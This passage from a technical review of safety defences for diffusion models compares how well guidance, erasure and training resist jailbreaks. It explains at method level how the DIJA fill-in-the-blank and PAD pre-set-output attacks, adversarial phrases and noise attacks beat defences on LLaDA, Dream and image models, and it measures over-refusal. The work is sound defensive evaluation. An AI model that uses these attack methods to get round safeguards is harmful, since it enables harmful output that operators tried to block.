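| VisualErase | 30.5% | 0% | 19.5% | 0% |

On UDA, VisualErase ranks last of the three when NudeNet is the judge, but level with STEREO under the new rule. VisualErase's large advantage in the text-free test appears with either judge. On 83 images with clear human labels, everything the new rule flagged was correct, but it missed 4 of the 19 explicit ones. It also counts a heavily blurred body as a success for the defence, and VisualErase sometimes produces such blurs.

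Choi and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and *Decoupled Safety Control* used NudeNet with a stricter threshold than the one in this table. Their rates probably also include some false alarms, which would make the defences look weaker than they are.

### Costs and practical value

Adversarially trained erasure can lower image quality, by an amount that depends on the concept. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, the unmodified model had an FID of 14.0 on harmless prompts (lower is better). AdvUnlearn raised it to 14.1 when erasing Van Gogh's style and to 15.4 when erasing nudity, which also made images follow their prompts less closely. STEREO's FID was 15.7 for nudity and 18.3 for Taylor Swift. SalUn, which retrains the most influential weights, stopped all the nudity attacks that used prompts or embeddings, but its FID of 31.1 indicates severe damage to ordinary images. VisualErase had an FID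 between 13.8 and 15.5 for the three concepts.

A defence may be worth having even if a determined person can beat it. SLD's max setting removed most of the inappropriate images on I2P, whose prompts come from real users. Most of those users were not trying to get around a safety system, and many may not have wanted harmful content at all. But SLD has high failure rates on adversarial prompts, so an operator can't treat it as protection against deliberate misuse.

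Kim and colleagues argue for several layers of defence, because a single method such as erasure may not be enough. Their safe denoiser and the controller in *Decoupled Safety Control* are designed to run on top of other guidance, and they add little time. The denoiser added 0.02 seconds to SAFREE's 4.2 seconds per image, and the controller added 0.16 seconds to 4.9 on different hardware. A hosted service can combine these layers with an erased model and a filter on the finished image.

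## How the text versions fare under attack

Text diffusion models at first seemed unusually hard to jailbreak. According to Yusuf and colleagues, later work found that the usual attacks didn't suit these models because the attacks were designed for autoregressive ones. Two attacks made for diffusion models did much better. DIJA gives the model a harmful text with blanks to fill in, and its creators reported success rates near 100%. PAD controls parts of the answer in advance so that the rest tends to comply, and it succeeded up to 97% of the time.

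Both attacks let the attacker set part of the output in advance, which none of the image tests in the previous section allowed. Guidance changes only the positions that the model fills in, so the attacker's words stay in place and every prediction has to fit around them.

The attack success rates for SAD and SADDER below come from a classifier released with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The rates for adaptive steering are averages over two other judge models. Judges can score the same responses very differently, so it is safer to compare rates only within one experiment.

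### Requests sent as written

The Instruct versions of LLaDA and Dream refuse most harmful requests without any added defence. On WildJailbreak, 4.6% of requests sent as written succeeded against LLaDA and 0.4% against Dream. With SAD, which steers away from a set of unsafe examples, the rates were 4.2% and 0.4%.

SAD had a much larger effect on refusals. Yusuf and colleagues searched the answers for typical refusal phrases and found them in 87.4% of LLaDA's answers without SAD but only 6.6% with it. On Dream, the share fell from 83.2% to 40.7%. They suggest that the guided models discuss the topic harmlessly instead of refusing outright. Llama Guard flagged more of the guided answers in several of these tests. They attribute this mainly to false alarms but can't rule out real harm.

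Part of the drop may be only a change of wording. In the later SADDER experiments, Yusuf and colleagues used XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. For LLaDA with the full-start version of SADDER, a phrase search found refusals in 53.5% of answers to the unsafe prompts, while WildGuard, a judge model that reads the whole answer, found them in 97.5%.

Some defences weakened Dream's refusals of unsafe prompts even when the prompts contained no attack. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, WildGuard classified none of the unmodified model's answers as harmful. With full-start SADDER, 6.9% were harmful, although this setting also cut refusals of safe prompts from 55.5% to 17.9%. With one version of DiffuGuard, which checks and rewrites finished blocks, 23.2% were harmful.

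### Rewritten prompts

In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Kim and Han tested two attacks that change only the prompt. One adds a ready-made adversarial phrase, and the other has a language model paraphrase the request. The table gives attack success rates on JailbreakBench, with DIJA for comparison. The safety reminder is a short instruction added to the prompt that tells the model to refuse unsafe requests.

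| Defence | LLaDA: added phrase | Paraphrase | DIJA | Dream: added phrase | Paraphrase | DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 6.2% | 85.5% | 0.0% | 19.8% | 35.8% |
| Safety reminder | 63.7% | 0.2% | 88.4% | 0.0% | 11.8% | 35.5% |
| DiffuGuard | 14.1% | 9.8% | 76.5% | 35.4% | 34.7% | 56.7% |
| Adaptive steering | 0.7% | 4.2% | 63.4% | 0.2% | 15.8% | 36.0% |

Adaptive steering almost eliminated the added-phrase attack on LLaDA. It had less effect on paraphrased requests, where the safety reminder did better on both models. But the reminder isn't reliable by itself, since it nearly doubled the added-phrase attack's success rate on LLaDA.

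On Dream, the reminder also had the lower average over the three attacks, at 15.8% against 17.3% for adaptive steering. It kept this lead on HarmBench and StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. A plain instruction had matched guidance on the Cognac benchmark, but that result left open whether guidance would hold up better when users tried to break the rule. These results suggest that it does on LLaDA but not on Dream.

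### DIJA and PAD

Adaptive steering reduced DIJA's success rate on LLaDA by about 20 percentage points on all three test sets, to between 63% and 70%. On Dream, the rate changed by two points or less. The next table shows how SAD and SADDER did against both attacks. The first row comes from the original SAD paper and uses WildJailbreak. The other rows come from the SADDER experiments, which used three random seeds and 100 HarmBench requests held back from tuning. "Earlier steering" appears to be an older version of Lee, Kim and Han's method.

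| Defence | LLaDA: DIJA | LLaDA: PAD | Dream: DIJA | Dream: PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD, original tests | 59.5% → 57.4% | 45.6% → 29.6% | 61.7% → 54.8% | 15.4% → 14.8% |
| SAD, later tests | 78.7% → 77.0% | 58.7% → 63.3% | 82.0% → 85.3% | 51.7% → 52.7% |
| SADDER | 78.7% → 79.0% | 58.7% → 57.7% | 82.0% → 77.7% | 51.7% → 52.7% |
| SADDER, full start | 78.7% → 78.3% | 58.7% → 57.0% | 82.0% → 78.7% | 51.7% → 42.7% |
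| Earlier steering | 78.7% → 48.7% | 58.7% → 30.3% | 82.0% → 68.0% | 51.7% → 33.3% |

SAD's best result is the drop from 45.6% to 29.6% for PAD on LLaDA. Yusuf and colleagues found similar drops of 10 to 17 points on three other sets of requests and on LLaDA-1.5, a version of the model with further preference training. The gain is too consistent to be chance. They suggest SAD works best against attacks that need the model to commit early to a harmful course, because SAD is active only in the early steps.

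The gain did not recur in the later tests, where PAD succeeded slightly more often with SAD than without it. Several settings had changed. The negation set was 1,000 harmful answers written by a Llama model in the original tests and 357 written by LLaDA in the later ones. The original sampler took 64 steps for 128 tokens at a temperature of 0.5, and the later one took 128 steps at a temperature of 1, which makes its choices more random. The original tables also report each defence at the setting that did best on the test prompts, so an operator should expect somewhat worse results. None of these differences clearly explains the whole gap, so SAD's protection against PAD may depend on details that an operator can't easily predict.

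Simpler defences beat SAD in its original tests. On LLaDA with WildJailbreak, a safety reminder alone cut PAD's success rate to 15.6%, about half the rate with SAD. A perplexity filter, which rejects text that looks unusual to another language model, cut DIJA's success rate to 12.2%. The filter did little against PAD and the reminder did nothing against DIJA, so an operator would need both. Adding SAD to the reminder lowered PAD's success rate further, to 11.8%. Adding SAD to DiffuGuard gave 30.2%, no better than SAD alone.

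SADDER barely changed DIJA's success rate on either model. Its clearest gain was against PAD on Dream, where the full-start version lowered the success rate by 9 points (95% interval 2.3 to 15.7). The share of answers that Llama Guard classified as unsafe fell by the same amount, but WildGuard classified slightly more answers as harmful than before.

The earlier steering method had by far the largest effect in the table, but the share of responses that Llama Guard rated unsafe under DIJA on LLaDA fell only from 82.0% to 79.7%. Perplexity rose from 9 to 36 in the same test, so some of the apparent protection may come from text too damaged to count as a successful answer.

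### Why DIJA is harder to stop

The attacker's fixed text seems to be the main obstacle to defending against DIJA. In the ablation by Lee, Kim and Han, most of the benefit against this attack came from masking part of the prompt and letting the model rewrite it. DiffuGuard's results in the SADDER experiments fit this explanation. DIJA succeeded 42.7% of the time on LLaDA and 33.3% on Dream when DiffuGuard's repair stage could rewrite the attacker's text as well as the model's own, compared with 70.7% and 69.3% when it could rewrite only the model's. The two versions also used different thresholds for starting a repair, so the difference may not come entirely from which text they could rewrite.

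A defence that may rewrite the user's text can interfere with infilling, which text diffusion models do well. A user who asks for a missing paragraph expects the rest of the essay to stay the same. An operator who doesn't offer infilling can more simply reject any request that contains mask symbols or part of an answer. That should block DIJA and PAD on a hosted service, but it can't protect a model whose weights are public.

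The evidence on Dream is also uncertain. Lee, Kim and Han measured a DIJA success rate of 35.8% on unmodified Dream with JailbreakBench, while Yusuf and colleagues measured 84.0% with the same model, attack and benchmark. Differences in the sampler or in how the teams prepared the attack are a more likely explanation than different judges alone, because the two teams' figures for LLaDA were much closer, at 85.5% and 78.0%. The finding that adaptive steering has no effect on Dream may therefore hold only for a weaker form of the attack.

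### Conflicting results for DiffuGuard

The DiffuGuard paper reports that the method lowered the average attack success rate from 47.9% to 14.7%. In other teams' experiments, its effect ranged from almost complete protection to making the model less safe.

| Experiment | Attack | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD paper, WildJailbreak | DIJA | 59.5% → 51.7% | 61.7% → 6.4% |
| SAD paper, HarmBench | DIJA | 53.5% → 54.0% | 56.2% → 51.5% |
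| SAD paper, WildJailbreak | PAD | 45.6% → 46.4% | 15.4% → 17.4% |
| SADDER paper, wider repair | PAD | 58.7% → 34.3% | 51.7% → 12.0% |
| SADDER paper, narrower repair | PAD | 58.7% → 57.3% | 51.7% → 49.0% |
| Adaptive steering paper, JailbreakBench | DIJA | 85.5% → 76.5% | 35.8% → 56.7% |
| Adaptive steering paper, JailbreakBench | Added phrase | 32.7% → 14.1% | 0.0% → 35.4% |

One likely cause is the threshold that triggers a repair. XSTest prompts contain no attacker's text, so the wider and narrower versions of the repair cover the same positions there and differ only in their thresholds. With the wider version's threshold, 23.2% of Dream's answers to unsafe prompts were harmful, compared with 0.2% or less with either of the two thresholds that Yusuf and colleagues tried for the narrower version. An overly sensitive threshold may cause refusals to be repaired, and the rewritten answers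 sometimes comply.

The same thing may have happened in the tests by Lee, Kim and Han, where Dream resisted nearly every request that had an added phrase until they switched DiffuGuard on. Their model also generated its answers in four blocks of 32 tokens, whereas the SAD tests followed DiffuGuard's protocol of a single 128-token block. If DiffuGuard checks each block, it has four chances to rewrite a refusal instead of one.

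Some of the good results are partly due to garbled text. Under PAD, the wider repair lowered Dream's rate from 51.7% to 12.0% by the HarmBench classifier. But the share of answers Llama Guard flagged as unsafe rose from 64.0% to 70.0%, and perplexity rose from 8.5 to 687. Answers this garbled may contain harmful phrases without carrying out the request, which would explain why the two classifiers' results moved in opposite directions.

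In the original SAD tests, DiffuGuard cut DIJA's success rate on Dream to about 6% on WildJailbreak and AdvBench, but had almost no effect on HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. The perplexity filter worked on the same two sets, with attack success rates of 13% and 22%, and failed on the other three, with rates between 56% and 88%. Two such different defences should not succeed and fail on the same sets. The runs may have differed in some setting, although Yusuf and colleagues describe the protocol as the same for all five sets.

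### Training the model to stop

Jeung and colleagues' A2D changes the model's weights instead of the sampler. It trains the model to stop when harmful content appears anywhere in the text. On LLaDA, it lowered DIJA's success rate from over 80% to 1.3%, far below what any form of guidance achieved on that model.

Training has an advantage over guidance here. Guidance leaves the attacker's text in place and adjusts the probabilities of the words that fit around it, whereas a model trained with A2D can respond to that text by stopping. Like concept erasure, A2D also works with the ordinary sampler.

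A2D has the same drawbacks as other changes to the weights, including more training for each new rule. It may also be weaker against attacks unlike those its training prepared it for, as AdvUnlearn was on images. The SAD and SADDER experiments don't include A2D, so there is no comparison with them under the same judges and prompts.

### Comparing the image and text results

The table compares the two records by what the tester controls. Arrows show the rate without and with the defence, except in the last row, where they show it before and after retraining.

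| Tester controls | Images | Text diffusion models |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary prompt | SLD max: 39% → 9% | SAD on LLaDA: 4.6% → 4.2% |
| An adversarial prompt | SLD max: 95% → 89%; concept removal guidance: 95% → 16% | Adaptive steering on LLaDA: 32.7% → 0.7% |
| Part of the output | not tested | SADDER on LLaDA, DIJA: 78.7% → 79.0% |
| The prompt's embedding | AdvUnlearn, Van Gogh's style: 44% | not tested |
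| The starting noise | AdvUnlearn, Van Gogh's style: 68% | not tested |
| Further training | ESD: 0.5% → 76.7% | not tested |

In both image and text models, a safety method can reduce unwanted content in everyday use and still fail under attack. SLD has this weakness on images. SADDER made LLaDA's ordinary continuations safer but did nothing against DIJA on the Instruct version. As with images, results for text models also differ widely between laboratories, most clearly for DIJA on Dream.

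Image results are less reliable for predicting how well guidance for text can do at its best. Concept removal guidance stopped most of the nudity attacks without retraining the model. No guidance method for text has done as well against DIJA. The difference probably comes from the attack, because adaptive steering's result on the added phrase is as good as the best image results.

Image tests with chosen starting noise may predict such failures better than those with adversarial prompts, because the tester controls part of the state from which generation starts, as in DIJA. Defences that had only learned to handle prompts did badly in the chosen-noise test. Adaptive steering shows a similar gap on LLaDA, where the added phrase succeeds 0.7% of the time and DIJA succeeds 63.4% of the time. This is only an analogy, and the text attack is easier to carry out. Choosing an image's starting noise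 usually requires running the model oneself, whereas any service that lets users leave blanks in a text also lets them control the text around the blanks.

### What remains untested

Masked diffusion always starts from the same row of masks, so nobody can choose its starting noise. A uniform-state model starts from random tokens, which someone running it could replace with tokens of their choice. The experiments on Duo and UDLM measured only toxic continuations, and both models are too small to provide much evidence about jailbreaks. Neither the SAD nor the SADDER experiments include DiffusionGemma.

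Recovery after unlearning is a larger gap in the testing. The only attack tried on MDU and EMDU, which remove facts from LLaDA and Dream, was rewording the questions. The tests did not include retraining the models or giving them text with the forgotten answer partly filled in. Researchers have restored erased content in image models and in an ordinary language model, and it would be surprising if text diffusion models were immune. It is unknown how quickly the forgotten facts would return, or how quickly the safety training in A2D could be undone.

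The attacks were also the same whether or not a defence was running. Yusuf and colleagues, for example, reused one set of prepared DIJA prompts for every method. An attacker who knows about the guidance could look for harm it misses. SAD is active only in the early steps and relies on a fixed set of examples, while adaptive steering starts its repair only if the first block looks unsafe. These methods might miss harm that develops later or is worded unlike the examples. Most image defences have not been tested against such an attacker either, so their results cannot be used to estimate how much protection would remain.

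## Testing a transferred method before relying on it

Published results for the same defence differ so much that an operator has to repeat the test on the model and sampler they plan to use. The order of the steps below matters because each measurement depends on the settings chosen before it.

### Step 1: fix the model, sampler and step count

Three sets of experiments tested DiffuGuard, which rewrites unsafe parts of finished blocks, on the Instruct version of Dream. All three used the DIJA attack and requests from HarmBench, but their results differ on whether DiffuGuard helps.

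| Experiments | Denoising steps | Judge | Attack success without DiffuGuard | With DiffuGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive steering | 128 | average of Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss | 46.5% | 64.3% |
| SAD | 64 | HarmBench classifier | 56.2% | 51.5% |
| SADDER, wider repair | 128 | HarmBench classifier | 82.0% | 33.3% |

Attack success rates without DiffuGuard already span 35 points, which means much of the disagreement is unrelated to the defence. An operator should therefore record the model version, answer length, block length, number of steps, temperature and method of preparing the attack, then run the undefended model with those settings. If its attack success rate is far from the published one, the published improvement is a poor guide.

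A service that will generate 128-token answers in 64 steps to save money should test the method at 64 steps. At that setting, the model reveals an average of two tokens per step instead of one, which makes combinations like "New Angeles" more likely and halves the number of chances to guide the output.

### Step 2: tune on separate prompts

Guidance methods have several settings, and if a team tries many of them on the test prompts, the best result will be partly due to luck. Suppose a defence does nothing and an attack succeeds half the time. If the team tries eight settings, each on its own 100 prompts, the lowest attack success rate will be about 43% by chance. Using the same prompts for all eight makes this effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

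For SADDER on LLaDA's Base version, Yusuf and colleagues searched over nine guidance strengths, four layers and three windows, though they did not try every combination. They used 300 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts for the original search and kept 600 others for the final results. The original SAD tables instead report the setting that did best on the test prompts, which may be one reason why SAD's gain over PAD on LLaDA did not recur.

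Tuning and testing can still be linked when they use separate prompts. Yusuf and colleagues used Llama Guard both to select the RealToxicityPrompts openings and to judge the continuations, so its mistakes affect both steps. They also used safe prompts from XSTest to calibrate DiffuGuard's repair threshold, then reported refusal rates on a set that included those prompts.

Tuning only for the lowest unsafe rate can favor a setting that lowers the rate by making the text incoherent. It is better to set a limit on perplexity first, then choose the setting with the lowest unsafe rate within that limit.

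Repeating the test with new random seeds doesn't make up for having few prompts. On 100 HarmBench requests, PAD's success rate against undefended Dream was 51.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across three seeds, but the 95% interval, which also allows for the choice of prompts, ran from 43.0% to 60.3%. With 600 prompts, the intervals for unsafe continuations extended about three points either side of the estimate. Comparing two defences on the same prompts and seeds gives a more precise estimate of the difference than comparing their separate intervals.

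### Step 3: measure safety with two judges

Judge models measure different things. In the SADDER experiments, the HarmBench classifier checked whether a response carried out the original request, while Llama Guard checked whether the response was unsafe when read alone. Llama Guard can therefore flag a garbled response full of harmful phrases that the HarmBench classifier does not.

This probably happened with DiffuGuard's wider repair on Dream. The HarmBench classifier rated only 33.3% of DIJA attacks as successful, but Llama Guard flagged 84.0% of the responses as unsafe, slightly more than the 80.7% it flagged without a defence. So at least half of all responses were unsafe according to Llama Guard but unsuccessful attacks according to HarmBench. The text was also badly garbled, with a perplexity of 537.

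DIJA complicates testing further because the response contains both the attacker's fixed text and the words the model filled in. Yusuf and colleagues scored the same Dream responses twice, once whole and once with only the filled-in parts.

| Defence | HarmBench: whole | HarmBench: filled-in parts | Llama Guard: whole | Llama Guard: filled-in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 76.0% | 80.7% | 48.7% |
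| SAD | 85.3% | 80.3% | 83.0% | 42.3% |
| SADDER | 77.7% | 72.3% | 81.7% | 57.3% |
| SADDER, full start | 78.7% | 75.7% | 79.7% | 39.7% |
| Earlier steering | 68.0% | 45.0% | 82.3% | 41.7% |
| DiffuGuard, wider repair | 33.3% | 22.0% | 84.0% | 44.7% |

Llama Guard's rate for undefended Dream falls by 32 points when the attacker's text is left out. Scoring whole responses can therefore hide an improvement. For example, the full-start version of SADDER changes Llama Guard's rate by one point on whole responses and by nine on the filled-in parts. But scoring only the filled-in parts can also be misleading, because a phrase like "the back door after midnight" means little without the sentence around it, and the attacker receives the whole text.

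The judges still disagree when the attacker's text is left out. On the filled-in parts, the HarmBench classifier rates SADDER 8 points safer than SAD, while Llama Guard rates it 15 points less safe, and neither difference is likely to be chance. A third judge, WildGuard, doesn't help settle the disagreement because it rated at least 96% of the responses harmful for every method in the table, whichever way they were scored.

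An operator should choose the main judge before seeing the results, report the second judge's results alongside, and read a sample of the responses on which the two disagree. Averaging the two judges' results, as *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* does, hides those disagreements. Even when the judges agree, the label may still be wrong. Yusuf and colleagues give an example in which DIJA is used to ask Dream for a campaign against hiring disabled people. With SAD, the model wrote about challenging stereotypes but kept an objective that favoured able-bodied candidates. Llama Guard labelled the answer safe, which Yusuf and colleagues consider partly wrong.

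### Step 4: measure fluency on harmful and harmless prompts

Other defences' answers to the same request were labelled safe for a different reason. The perplexity filter left only the word "assistant", and DiffuGuard produced a jumble of repeated words and fragments. These outputs prevent harm, but they don't show that the model can respond sensibly to a harmful request.

Perplexity reveals much of this damage if the test includes toxic prompts. On LLaDA with RealToxicityPrompts, the earlier hidden-state steering method barely changed perplexity on harmless prompts but raised it from 21 to 225 on toxic ones. This means GPT-2 Large gave each token a typical probability of about 1 in 225 instead of 1 in 21. The increase is probably concentrated on toxic prompts because the method removes part of a "harmful" direction from the hidden states, which changes them most when the prompt is harmful.

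Harmless prompts still need testing, because with the settings chosen for BeaverTails the same method damaged them even more than the harmful ones.

Repetitive or bland text is easy to predict, so lower perplexity isn't always better. In Yusuf and colleagues' comparison on MDLM, SAD lowered perplexity from 49.0 to 34.6, but similarity to human continuations on harmless prompts fell slightly, from 0.555 to 0.537. Perplexity scores are comparable only if the same scoring model produced them. For LLaDA, the SAD experiments used a version of perplexity that hides one word at a time and predicts it from the words on both sides, which gives far lower values.

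A useful summary would be the share of responses that are both safe and readable, with the readability limit taken from the undefended model. Average perplexity combines readable and unreadable responses, so a few very broken ones can shift it a lot.

### Step 5: measure refusals and over-refusal

Fewer refusals can mean that a model has become more helpful, more dangerous or just less formulaic. SAD nearly eliminated LLaDA's refusals of harmful WildJailbreak requests but barely changed attack success. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, refusals fell from 99.6% to 3.5% and attack success stayed at zero.

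Some of the new answers may be harmful. When Yusuf and colleagues added SAD to DiffuGuard on HarmBench requests, the share of answers that Llama Guard flagged as harmful rose from 4.6% to 11.8%. Even if every added flag was correct, the increase would explain only a small part of the 61-point drop in refusals that SAD caused on those requests. Most of the missing refusals must have become harmless discussion or refusals worded differently.

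The phrase search can't separate these, and it can also count an apology followed by compliance as a refusal.

SAD may even have steered the model away from refusal phrases. If SAD's negation set included refusals from the Llama model, SAD would have treated "I'm sorry" as unsafe text. In the later experiments, Yusuf and colleagues filtered refusals out of the negation set, and SAD then left LLaDA's refusal rate on XSTest's unsafe prompts unchanged at 93.7%. The prompts and settings also differed, so this is only a clue, but an operator can easily search a negation set for refusals before using it.

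Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, needs a judge that reads the whole answer. The table shows results for Dream on XSTest.

| Defence | Safe prompts refused: phrase search | Safe prompts refused: WildGuard | Unsafe prompts answered harmfully: WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 55.5% | 0.0% |
| SADDER | 26.1% | 41.1% | 0.0% |
| SADDER, full start | 7.1% | 17.9% | 6.9% |
| DiffuGuard, wider repair | 6.7% | 64.1% | 23.2% |

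DiffuGuard nearly eliminated over-refusal when measured by a search for refusal phrases, but when measured with WildGuard, it made over-refusal worse and also led to harmful answers. Its rewriting probably damages the standard opening phrases of refusals without making the answers more helpful.

Missing labels can also distort these rates. WildGuard returned a usable label for 84% of Dream's answers to safe prompts without a defense, but for only 75% with SADDER. In the table, SADDER appears to cut refusals by 14.4 points, but the drop was 8.6 points on prompts whose answers were labeled both with and without SADDER. For the full-start version, the same correction changes the drop only from 37.6 to 35.4 points.

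### Step 6: compare at equal compute

Methods that remask and regenerate text run the model more often, and an operator could use those extra runs for a simpler method such as best-of-2. On LLaDA with RealToxicityPrompts, SADDER had an unsafe rate of 30.6% when it remasked every risky token, using about 47 model runs per answer. Best-of-2 needed 64 runs to reach the same rate, but its perplexity was 20.9, compared with 35.8 for SADDER.

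On Dream with BeaverTails, the earlier steering method took about 56 runs and had no effect on safety. Best-of-2 took only eight more runs and cut the unsafe rate from 38.7% to 32.5%.

The number of model runs doesn't include time spent on classifiers or on comparing drafts with unsafe examples. In the MDLM test, best-of-8 took two hours and eight-particle steering took almost nine, although both need the same number of runs. Operators should therefore also measure time on their own hardware and record how long a user waits, since a service can write several best-of-N candidates in parallel but has to carry out remasking steps in sequence.

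### Step 7: include a plain instruction and best-of-N

A short reminder to refuse unsafe requests adds almost no overhead, so a guidance method has to outperform it to be worth using. On LLaDA-1.5, the PAD attack succeeded 43.6% of the time without a defence, 29.0% with SAD and 10.8% with the reminder. SAD would look like a clear success if it were compared only with the undefended model.

However, the result depends on the model. Lee, Kim and Han averaged success rates across three attacks on HarmBench requests. On Dream, the reminder lowered the rate from 21.3% to 14.7%, while adaptive steering lowered it only to 19.3%. On LLaDA, the reminder had no effect (50.5%, compared with 50.4% without it), while adaptive steering lowered the rate to 24.9%. An operator who tested only Dream would reject adaptive steering, even though it is useful on LLaDA.

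Best-of-N is the other simple baseline, and it is missing from the main jailbreak comparisons for SAD, SADDER and adaptive steering. It did very well on toxic continuations, but that result may not carry over to DIJA, where every candidate contains the same harmful text from the attacker. Best-of-N is easy to add to a test because it needs only finished answers and a classifier.

### Why image tests aren't enough

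Most of the image experiments on nudity measured safety with a detector and image quality with FID. A detector such as NudeNet does not need the prompt, because nudity is visible in the picture. It makes mistakes, such as the false alarms on armour and puppets, but people can usually correct them by looking at the picture. The harm in a text often depends on the request and on whether any instructions in it would work, which is harder for both a classifier and a person to assess.

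The image experiments usually measured FID on harmless prompts. A team that tested text models the same way would have approved the earlier steering method on LLaDA with RealToxicityPrompts, because the damage appeared only on toxic prompts.

Image tests have a milder version of this problem, because a heavily blurred body can count as a success for the defence. They have no direct counterpart to the refusal tests, since Stable Diffusion doesn't respond to requests with written refusals.

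### Reading one published row

The full-start version of SADDER on Dream has one of the more promising rows in Yusuf and colleagues' jailbreak results.

| Measure | Undefended Dream | SADDER, full start |
|---|---|---|
| DIJA success, HarmBench classifier | 82.0% | 78.7% |
| DIJA responses flagged by Llama Guard | 80.7% | 79.7% |
| DIJA perplexity | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| PAD success, HarmBench classifier | 51.7% | 42.7% |
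| PAD responses flagged by Llama Guard | 64.0% | 55.0% |
| PAD perplexity | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| Refusals of safe XSTest prompts, WildGuard | 55.5% | 17.9% |

The set-up is sound, with separate test requests and the same number of model runs in both columns. Perplexity rose only a little, so broken text doesn't explain the results.

Against DIJA, the changes are too small to matter. Against PAD, the success rate fell by nine points according to both judges in the table, but rose by three according to WildGuard, well within the uncertainty. The benefit is probably real but modest, and more than 40% of attacks still succeed. The row doesn't include a plain instruction for comparison. In the original SAD tests, which used other requests, a reminder cut PAD's success rate on Dream from 15.4% to 8.8%, a larger relative drop.

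The last line looks like the best result, but the model now answers 6.9% of unsafe prompts harmfully. If a service received 1,000 requests like those in XSTest, 50 of them unsafe, the full-start version would prevent around 340 needless refusals and add three or four harmful answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those answers contain. The XSTest runs used the guidance settings for DIJA, so the refusal result may not apply to a model tuned against PAD.

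On this evidence, an operator shouldn't use the full-start version as Dream's defence against jailbreaks. It could be worth trying to reduce over-refusal, provided a separate filter checks the finished answers and catches most of the harmful ones.
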